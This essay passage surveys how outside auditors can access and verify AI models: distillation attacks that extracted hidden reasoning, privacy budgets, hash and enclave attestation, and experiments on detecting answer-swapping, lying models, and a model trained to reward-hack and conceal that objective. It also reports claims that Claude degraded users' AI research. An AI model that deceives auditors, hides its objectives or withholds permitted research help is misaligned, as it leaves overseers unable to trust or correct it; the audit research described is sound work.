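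OpenAI had already restricted its API in 2023, when it stopped letting customers combine word probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply. The combination had let researchers see the probability the model assigned to a sentence they chose. Michaelov and colleagues need that probability for their test about the camper and the sweater full of leaves.

Evaluators also need more samples when they can't see probabilities. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, suggest owners could give evaluators the probabilities and rely on a legal agreement to prevent extraction. That seems reasonable for a few known evaluators, though it wouldn't help an independent researcher with an ordinary account.

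### Copying a model through its answers

In 2026 developers worry more about distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers, than about having one layer of a model extracted. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and a competitor can distil those same models through a text endpoint.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation, saying the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

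The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. Anthropic found that models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a standard coding test, compared with 71.8% for models trained on summaries, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's defences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning.

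Both companies have since made this much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. By early December, some copiers had switched targets, with Chinese developers rushing to distil Google's newest models instead, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

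These defences also affect research. On Claude Fable 5.2, customers can no longer edit earlier messages and send them back with the reasoning the model originally produced. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. A researcher might remove a hint from the prompt to see whether the same reasoning still leads to the same answer. O'Shei objects more broadly that the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, so hiding it can let a bad process run for longer.

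An evaluator can also look like a copier. Anthropic points out that a copier's prompts may each seem harmless, and that the pattern shows only when thousands of similar prompts arrive from coordinated accounts. But an evaluator looking for rare behaviour may also send 30,000 versions of one prompt. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three Anthropic described, involved just over 150,000 exchanges, only five times as many. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education and security research accounts because copiers often posed as such customers.

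The filter that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning makes mistakes on fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to 许. At that rate, an evaluator would lose fewer than 30 of 30,000 requests, and Anthropic would still charge for them. The rate may be higher for evaluators, who send more unusual prompts than most customers.

The American agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. This could be worse for an evaluator than a suspended account, because a company that mistook her for a copier would give her answers that ordinary customers don't get, and she would publish the results without knowing. Anthropic hid Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work so that it could release the model quickly. It later made them visible and called the earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff", in an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer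 who blogs about AI. Those limits had a different purpose, but a researcher who ran into one would have had the same problem. Owners should at least exempt known evaluators from altered answers.

Fear of copying is a weak reason to deny auditors access to a text endpoint that is already on sale. Copiers can buy the same replies, and an auditor whose identity is known adds very little risk. Copying is a better reason for caution about sharing a model's full reasoning or an unreleased model, because copiers can't buy those.

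### When harmless answers combine

Answers drawn from usage logs can reveal a secret when combined, even if the owner carefully approves each question. Suppose a hospital gives its 5,000 employees access to a chatbot. One researcher asks how many of them asked it for advice about alcohol dependence last year, and the answer is 214. Another asks the same question about employees hired before December, and the answer is 213. If the hospital hired only one person in December, anyone who sees both answers knows that that person asked about alcohol dependence.

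Neither number looks risky, and a rule against reporting on groups of fewer than ten people would allow both. The researchers may not know each other. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to compare each new answer with everything the owner has already released. After 1,000 answers, the reviewer has to compare the next one with 1,000 single answers and 499,500 pairs, and it may also reveal something when combined with three or more earlier answers.

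The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that this is a general problem. In their setup, a database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, and anyone can pick a group and ask how many people in it have a "yes". If the error in every answer is much smaller than √n, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct almost the whole database. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than n, and the calculation is practical on a computer.

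For 200 people, √n is about 14, so an owner that always answers to within one or two people will eventually give away nearly everyone's secret. The attacker must be able to choose groups freely, and a human reviewer would probably become suspicious of hundreds of questions about random sets of users. For a million people, the attacker would need more questions than human reviewers could read. Automatic approval removes both obstacles, and so does an endpoint that returns counts from a log and accepts any combination of filters. A fixed API can therefore leak in this way too.

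### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy limits how much all the answers together can reveal about one person. A procedure M, which takes a database and returns a partly random answer, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of possible answers S and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one record. In other words, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01 and about 2.7 when ε is 1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, including who joined the hospital in December.

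An owner can achieve this by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The noise needs a scale of

b = Δ/ε

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1. The average size of the error is b, and 95% of answers fall within about 3b of the truth.

When the owner answers several questions about the same data with epsilons ε₁, ε₂, …, εₖ, the combined ε is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. The owner can therefore set a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering once researchers have used it up.

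Suppose the total budget is 1 and researchers want to ask 100 counting questions. If they split the budget equally, each question gets an ε of 0.01, so the noise scale is 1/0.01 = 100 and most answers fall within 300 of the truth. An error of that size matters more for small groups than for large ones. The table assumes that 6% of the replies in each group are toxic.

| Conversations in the group | True number of toxic replies | Range for 95% of answers | As a percentage of the group |
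|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 59,700 to 60,300 | 5.97% to 6.03% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 300 to 900 | 3% to 9% |
| 200 | 12 | −288 to 312 | No useful information |

The noise would hardly affect an audit of a whole chatbot based on a million conversations, but it would ruin an audit of how the chatbot treats speakers of a rare language if there were only 200 conversations to study. Auditors often care most about small groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

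Researchers can get more from the same budget by dividing it unevenly. If they spend half of it on the group of 200, the noise scale for that question falls to 2, and most answers fall between 6 and 18. The remaining 99 questions have a noise scale of 198, but when a question covers a million conversations, most answers are still within 0.06 percentage points of the truth. More refined methods of adding up epsilons would roughly halve the noise in the original example, if the owner accepts a one-in-a-million allowance for the guarantee to fail.

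The example protects single conversations, but a person may have many. If the log includes up to 50 conversations per user, removing one user can change a count by 50. Protecting everything a user typed therefore raises the noise scale from 100 to 5,000, so even the figure for a million conversations is accurate only to within about 1.5 percentage points. The owner could include fewer conversations per user, but that would under-represent heavy users, who may be the people an auditor worries about most.

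A budget also gives the model's owner a new way to turn researchers down. Early projects might use it all, leaving nothing for an auditor who arrives after a scandal. An owner that dislikes a question could claim that the budget has run out. The owner should publish the total budget and how much each project has used, which would also let readers judge whether a surprising result could be noise.

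Differential privacy does little to protect trade secrets. It hides individual records while keeping overall patterns accurate, and a competitor wants those patterns. For example, it could hide whether one document was in the training data, but it would still reveal accurately that, say, a fifth of the data was computer code. Hurel and colleagues nonetheless list it as a defence against "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a company's methods to build a similar model.

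### What protection costs the researcher

Besides adding noise, owners can restrict who can query the model, where researchers work and what they can take away, but each restriction has a drawback for the researcher.

| Protection | What it helps prevent | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | Bulk copying and identification of users | Results for small groups, and the raw examples that might explain an odd figure |
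| Logging of queries | Slow extraction over many requests | Secrecy of test questions and methods |
| Vetting | Access by impostors and competitors | Weeks or months of waiting, and exclusion of people without a suitable employer or nationality |
| Closed computing environment | Removal of weights or data | Familiar tools, internet access and easy debugging |
| On-site work | Remote theft and shared passwords | Travel, and control over working hours |
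| Contracts | Misuse of what a researcher has legitimately seen | Some freedom to publish, keep records or work for other companies |

The framework by Hurel and colleagues helps match these protections to the risk. It rates types of access against seven security risks and the possible use of a model for real-world harm. It rates access to a model's outputs as a medium risk for model theft and a high risk for bypassed safeguards. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft. The ability to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user.

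The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of their real-world cases involve evaluators who leaked something. The closest is Meta's LLaMA, which soon appeared in full on a file-sharing network after the company sent it to approved researchers in 2023. Those researchers had received the weights themselves, so the case supports keeping weights on the owner's servers more than restricting queries. Limits on queries would also not have prevented another case, in which a contractor left guidance for training Anthropic's models in an open folder.

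Some of their recommendations, such as passwords that expire automatically and accounts that close at the end of a project, prevent intruders from using forgotten access and add almost no work for evaluators. Others could damage the evaluation. A contract may require an evaluator to destroy her data afterwards, but if the company later disputes her findings and has retired the model, she has no evidence to support them. An independent body could keep a sealed copy of the records.

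Hurel and colleagues argue that security concerns should not impede evaluations that are critical to safety. They don't define how much access is sufficient, so this principle doesn't settle disputes between owners and evaluators, but it does suggest how an owner should respond when access is rated high risk. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities may require removing its safeguards, which they rank among the riskiest forms of access. The owner can have the evaluator work in a closed environment or at the owner's offices, which is less convenient for the evaluator but still allows the test.

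### Evaluators have secrets too

Logging and code review protect the owner by showing it what researchers do. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this neglects the evaluator's need for privacy. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator needs information about the model, and the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and handling information securely. The easiest way for the owner to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluator's work.

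The owner might train on the test questions, and questions about cyberattacks or other national security matters may be dangerous if they leak. The scoring method can also be worth hiding. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls only during them. An AI company might not need such software, since it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

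Some companies offer not to log the prompts sent to their APIs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. OpenMined's form of flexible access reveals more to the model's owner, who also reads the evaluator's code and can see exactly what she suspects and how she will measure it.

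There is a case for letting a model's owner see the tests. After an early evaluation by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but reply that owners could provide more access and information without seeing the tests. Evaluators might still waste time rediscovering what the company already knew, but that may be acceptable in exchange for independence. Others may object that the public would find it hard to trust secret tests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators, and that only sensitive tests need to stay secret.

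They consider three ways to protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, but owners would have to give up some control. Cryptography might one day prove that an API operator isn't recording prompts, though they knew of no work on this. Secure enclaves looked promising but had supported only a simple benchmark test, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Google DeepMind's 2026 test with PySyft later hid prompts and replies from the owner of a much more capable model.

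Hiding an evaluator's code is harder than hiding her prompts, because the owner normally reads the code to protect its users. For counts from a log, differential privacy could partly replace that review. Software running inside an enclave could accept only questions written in a restricted language, add the required noise and deduct each answer from the privacy budget. Nobody at the company would read the questions. The evaluator could keep her methods secret, but she would have to accept noisy answers and could not study very small groups in detail.

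## Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

An outside researcher doesn't have a copy of the model, so she can't be sure she is studying the one customers use. The owner could mislead her in ways that would leave her results looking normal. With a fixed API, it could answer her requests from a safer version of the model or filter the replies it sends to her account. With flexible query access, it could delete the worst conversations from the log before running her code on the rest.

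An evaluator can also end up testing a different system from the one she has in mind when nobody is cheating. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 switched users to a lesser model if it detected signs that they might do something harmful. An evaluator who sends alarming prompts to such a system has to check which model answered, or she may attribute one model's replies to another.

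Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company says about its servers. In November 2026 some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who replied that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". The spokesperson said the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it was caused by training or by a change made at serving time.

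### An election test through two interfaces

A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 led to a dispute about interfaces. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test and described it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

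McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

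Both statements could be true. Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve replies to people who ask for voting advice. Those instructions don't apply to API customers, who write their own. But the errors at issue were mostly about facts such as registration deadlines, for which web search probably matters more than the default instructions. In Anthropic's tests, two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, so a researcher who used the API without web search would have tested a much less informed system. The non-profit probably did use web search, because it counted more than 1.5 million citations in the services' answers.

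NPR described the non-profit's comparison as internal, and the comparison's value depends on how many questions it covered. If the researchers asked 200 questions through each interface, and Claude got 33% wrong through the API and 25% wrong on the website, the standard error of that 8-point difference would be about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers could then reasonably call the results comparable even though Claude did noticeably better on the website.

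Companies had given a similar answer in 2024. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* notes that Meta and Google both expected their chatbots to reflect their work on voter information better than their APIs did. Anthropic said its election safeguards would reach the chatbot first. A Proof News journalist later asked one Claude model a question about bribery through both the chatbot and the API and got three different answers. This is weak evidence that the interfaces differ, since a model's answers also vary at random.

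An owner could prevent much of this argument by offering researchers an endpoint with the same instructions, filters and web search as the consumer app. Researchers would then need a way to check that the endpoint matched the app.

### Comparing the audit's answers with the product's

An auditor who sees only the interface that the owner built for audits can't detect well-planned cheating, however many requests she sends. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. The owner knows the auditor's questions and the standard it has to meet. If the model's real answers meet the standard, the owner returns them. Otherwise, it looks for a consistent set of answers that meets the standard and returns those instead.

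One proposed remedy is to compare the audit interface with a source that the owner can't tailor to the auditor, such as the public product. A simulation of this used a small model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicted "yes" for women only 24% as often as for men, far below the 80% that the auditor required. The simulated owner kept this model in its product but changed 32% of the "no" predictions for women to "yes" in the audit interface, which was enough to pass.

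The auditor checked 127 of her 750 queries against the product. The product had no field for gender, so she guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Her wrong guesses would have produced about seven mismatches even if the owner was honest. To keep the risk of a false accusation at 5%, she accused the owner only if she found about a dozen or more mismatches. She detected the cheating 70% of the time. With about 340 cross-checks she detected it every time, but she had fewer queries left for measuring bias.

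This works only if the auditor gets the error rate from an independent source, such as a census. If the owner supplied the figure, it could overstate the errors and hide its changes among them. The owner also must not recognise the auditor when she uses the product, so Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate ordinary users.

During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface. Such discrepancies justify an investigation, but the cause could be a faulty API.

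A chatbot is harder to check than the simulated model, which always gave the same answer to the same input. The auditor has to compare rates instead of single answers, which can take thousands of requests. A company may well suspend an ordinary account that sends that many. She could also test the audit interface against private data with known answers, which Garcia Bourrée and others tried in a separate experiment.

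An auditor could check a usage log in a similar way. She and some volunteers would use the chatbot through ordinary accounts, keep copies of their conversations, and later submit code that looks for those conversations in the log. If the owner had deleted a random 5% of the log, the chance that 100 saved conversations would all remain would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An owner that wanted to hide toxic replies would delete only those, so the saved conversations would have to include some toxic replies.

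Researchers already have to trust an AI company's logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Anthropic ran the data collection and gave them aggregate results. The groups analysed those results independently but relied on Anthropic to produce them from the real conversations.

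### Testing whether two services run the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two services produce replies from the same probability distribution. The tester sends both services the same prompts, collects several replies to each, and measures how similar the replies are. The measure that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. She then calculates

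D = S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂

where S₁₁ is the average similarity between two replies from service 1 to the same prompt, S₂₂ is the same for service 2, and S₁₂ is the average similarity between a reply from one service and a reply from the other. Suppose replies from the same service match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but replies from different services match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both services ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero.

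Some difference arises by chance. To find out how much, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two services many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. If the original D is larger than 95% of the values from the shuffles, she concludes that the services differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median success rate of 77.4% at detecting that someone had compressed a model or watermarked its text. It also detected every swap between models from different families. Swaps between closely related models were harder to detect. For example, the test distinguished the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

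Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them produced different distributions from the weights that Meta had published. Chance alone would explain only one or two of these at the 5% false-alarm rate used in the simulations. Each test cost less than a dollar. The companies may have had ordinary reasons for the differences, such as rounding the weights to save money or setting something incorrectly, and an auditor can't determine from the test which reason applies.

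Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can compare its API's current answers with those from a month earlier to detect an unannounced update. They can also compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's on sets of mathematics and science questions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because it covers only the prompts they tried.

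The test is less useful for comparing an API with a consumer app. The app's hidden instructions alter its replies, so the test would probably report a difference even if both used the same weights. A match would be more informative, provided the owner hadn't recognised the auditor's accounts.

### Identifying a model from its token counts

Researchers use fingerprinting to try to identify the model behind an endpoint from characteristic features of its responses. *Real Money, Fake Models* used one such method alongside the equality test, and the two methods gave broadly consistent results.

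Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried a much cheaper fingerprint based on the number of prompt tokens that an API reports for billing. Models divide text into tokens differently, so their counts for the same texts should differ. If one endpoint reports 10, 14 and 20 tokens for three texts and another reports 13, 17 and 23, the difference is always three, so they probably divide text the same way and the second adds three more tokens of hidden instructions or formatting. Chen sent 30 texts to each pair of endpoints and calculated the share of texts that had the most common difference.

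With a cut-off of 0.725, the method correctly classified all of the first 12 pairs of endpoints as coming from the same model family or from different ones. Chen kept that cut-off and applied it to 12 new pairs, but only six produced enough data, because the others ran into rate limits, account restrictions or missing token counts. The method correctly classified both of the usable pairs from different families, but only two of the four from the same family. With so few pairs, the true detection rate for related models could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

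Chen's main hypothesis, that token counts can identify a model's family, therefore failed. Two models in one family may divide text differently, and a dishonest service could report false counts. An auditor might still use the counts as an easy way to notice changes. If every count rose by 40 tokens overnight, the owner might have lengthened the model's hidden instructions, and the auditor would know to repeat her tests.

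### Hashes and secure enclaves

All of these checks compare outputs. Checks inside the owner's systems can identify the model file itself, usually by its hash, a short number computed from the file. Changing one weight changes the hash completely, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An owner can therefore publish its model's hash before an audit without revealing any weights.

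A published hash proves little by itself, because the owner could publish the hash of one file and run another. An auditor needs a trustworthy machine, such as a secure enclave, to compute the hash of the file that is actually running. As OpenMined explains, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip, and the chip produces a hash of the software it is running. The signed statement containing this hash is called an attestation.

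1. The owner and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, compute the hash of its weights, run the auditor's tests and release only the scores. Both read the code and compute the program's hash.
2. The owner starts the program in an enclave, and the chip signs an attestation.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with her own. If they match, she encrypts her test questions so that only this enclave can read them.
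4. The owner loads the model, also encrypted, and the program computes the hash of the weights.
5. The program runs the tests and returns the scores together with that hash, signed inside the enclave.

If the hash matches the published one, the auditor knows which file produced the scores. For this, she has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, but not the model's owner. The hash should also cover any hidden instructions, filters and settings that affect the replies, because the owner could otherwise change the results without changing the weights.

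AI companies have little public experience with this kind of proof. Google DeepMind's test with PySyft was designed to hide the evaluators' questions, not to prove which model served Gemini's users.

An enclave can't verify that a usage log is complete, but hashes can make it harder to edit the log afterwards. The owner could publish a hash of each day's log at midnight. If an auditor's code ran on that log a year later, it would recompute the hash and reveal any change. To delete something undetected, the owner would have to do it the same day, before knowing what auditors would ask.

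### Sealed records and later replay

An owner can also keep records that auditors check at random later. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to check that the company did the work as agreed. The company records a hash for every training step and regularly saves the full state of the training run. After training, it seals the records with a combined hash so that it can't alter them without detection. The auditor chooses some steps at random only after the records are sealed. She restores the last state saved before each step, repeats the training from there and compares the result with the record.

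The company can't prepare for the check because it doesn't know which steps she will choose. But she may miss a small amount of cheating. If the company cheated on k of N steps and she checks s of them, the probability that she picks at least one bad step is

1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If she checks 10 of 200 steps, the probability is 5% for one bad step and about 23% for five. She would have to check 74 steps to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of five.

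Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this work by checking steps with unusual training statistics more often. In two tests where the company had changed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, this cut the time for a full audit by 49% and 67%. When the company had instead skipped some updates, the statistics rarely looked unusual, and the guided audit took 38% longer than a purely random one. The time saved may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew what kind of cheating to expect when they decided how many steps to check.

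The auditor in this system sees the model and the training data, which the owner of a closed model would rarely allow. An enclave could do the replaying instead. The system checks only how a company trained a model, but an owner could apply the same procedure to a chatbot's replies. The owner would seal a record of each prompt, reply, model version and random setting, and the auditor would later have a random sample replayed. If a different model had written 1% of the replies, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

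Exact replay is difficult because graphics chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. Xia and colleagues used special settings to avoid this problem, and exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A company serving millions of people would have to accept similar restrictions on its servers. Otherwise, the auditor would have to tolerate small differences between runs, which could hide a small change to the model.

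### From the attested model to the one users get

OpenMined's five set-ups for flexible access differ in how many of these protections they include. Set-up 1, used in the toxicity tutorial, is the cheapest and requires the auditor to trust the owner. From set-up 1 to set-up 3, auditors can ask more kinds of questions, and from 3 to 5 they gain ways to verify the results. OpenMined considers it "very difficult" for an owner to fake, swap or tamper with anything in a properly built set-up 5. Its guide gives working instructions only for set-up 1, so the tutorial doesn't test this design goal.

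Even in a perfect set-up 5, an attestation shows that a certain file produced the auditor's scores on a certain machine. It doesn't show that the company's other machines use the same file to answer the public. OpenMined itself asks how consumers can know that their answers come from an audited model, but leaves the question for later work on audit registries, signed hashes and digital identity.

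A company could help auditors check that its public service uses the audited model by running the service in enclaves and attaching a signed receipt to every reply, with hashes of the model, instructions and filters that produced it. Auditors could collect receipts through ordinary accounts and compare the hashes with those of the audited versions. The receipts would also show when a system like Fable 5 had switched to another model. However, the company would have to change its whole service, whereas an audit needs only a few machines, so it is unlikely to do this unless customers or regulators insist.

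Receipts would also show frequent mismatches for harmless reasons. Companies update their systems constantly, and a small bug fix changes a hash as completely as a new model does. An auditor could use the equality test to judge how much the replies had changed and decide whether to repeat the audit. She would have to include prompts on the subjects she had audited, since an update could change replies on those subjects while leaving most others unchanged.

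## What each level of access finds: the experiments

An auditor who is sure she is testing the deployed model may still miss a fault that she could have found with more access. Researchers long argued from general principles about how much access an audit needs. More recently, several groups have tested this, usually by planting a fault in a model and comparing how often auditors with different levels of access find it.

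### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can mislead an auditor as well as miss problems. A model can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way that the test didn't reveal. Prompting is also a poor way to find a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A model that withstands white-box attacks offers more assurance than one that withstands ordinary prompts.

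*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access by comparing it with access to the training data, training procedure or network design. Models that share any one of these can still behave differently, so an auditor who sees only those materials can't tell how the finished system behaves. She can find out by querying it, much as a crash test shows how a car behaves. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, let her try situations that haven't arisen yet, and still work after the developer changes the model's architecture.

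The paper adds that AI systems are easier to test this way than people are. To test a company's human recruiters, an auditor would have to gather them all and watch them judge sample applications, and they could hide their prejudices during the test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an AI system's owner who knows the auditor's questions can return a consistent set of false answers, so the paper goes too far when it says black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice.

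The two positions are compatible, because the paper calls black-box access a minimum that is not enough for every audit. It gives the example of Facebook, which around 2017 used a News Feed formula that gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula might have raised the problem earlier. How much each extra kind of access adds is still disputed.

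### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor can find with different levels of access on three tasks. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network trained to do the audit from the information available to it. They varied how much access the network had to the audited model's internals, how many queries it could make, and its size, which they used as the measure of computing power.

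They then looked for combinations of access depth and query count that gave equally good results. If an auditor with deep access and few queries does as well as one with shallow access and many queries, the auditor and the model's owner can negotiate over which to use. An owner that refuses to show activations could offer more queries instead.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and measured the error in the auditor's estimates. Seeing more of a classifier's internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was reasonably large. Enlarging that network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10.

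More queries help because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If the model outputs "yes" for about half of each group, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5 with two people from each group and 0.1 with 50. Seeing the activations for the same few people does little to make up for the small sample. The question about unequal refusals also concerns a difference between two averages, so an auditor with a text endpoint should ask for a higher rate limit before asking for activations.

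Choosing the queries well can help even more. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better a hate-speech detector worked on comments about one group than on comments about another. Its program trains two small language models to imitate the detector. Both must roughly match every answer received so far, but one makes the performance gap between the groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The program then queries the detector on the comments where the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until they nearly agree on the gap.

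The program needed 144 queries on average to bring the error down to 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced between groups. The researchers had deliberately made this detector very biased. In a more realistic test of GPT-4.1-mini's ability to identify people's professions from their biographies, the program needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748.

The method works better with a text endpoint than with a system that has human review, because each round of queries depends on the answers from the previous round.

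### Swapped answers and lies

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query, runs the model on a different input and reports the result as the answer. The developer picks the closest input that gets the opposite prediction with similar confidence, so the answer doesn't look odd. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect auditor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

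With only the model's predictions, the auditor scored about 0.50, no matter how large it was or how many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, which brings the average to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still contains traces of the input the model actually received.

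That average is far from reliable detection, although auditors with more queries did better. The simulated developer also handed over real activations for the substitute input. A developer cheating more carefully could invent activations to fit the original query, though this would be harder than changing an answer. An auditor who can't get activations can instead compare the audit interface with the public product.

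In the remaining task, the auditor had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

An auditor trained on 100 labelled transcripts, with access to one hidden layer, had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of an auditor trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. With Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers, so a rule about access based on one model may not suit another.

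An owner could provide this much access through a fixed endpoint. For each reply, the auditor used a layer's average activations, compressed to 256 numbers, which a server could return without running the auditor's code.

The auditor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, however. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 on the kind it had trained on to 0.67 on others. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the auditor did no better than guessing on the Llama and Mistral models (0.49 and 0.47). Training it on more transcripts often made it worse at recognising new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

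Researchers can't rely on a ready-made lie detector to tell whether a model is asserting something it represents as false. They have to collect examples of the lies they care about, train new probes, and check that the probes don't react to honest replies. This is much easier if they can run their own code on the model's activations.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three of these tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They planted this objective partly with invented documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to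 conceal the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed had only API access, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but only one team worked through the API, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. If the training data included the documents used to instill the objective, an auditor might find the objective with a text search, without examining the model's activations.

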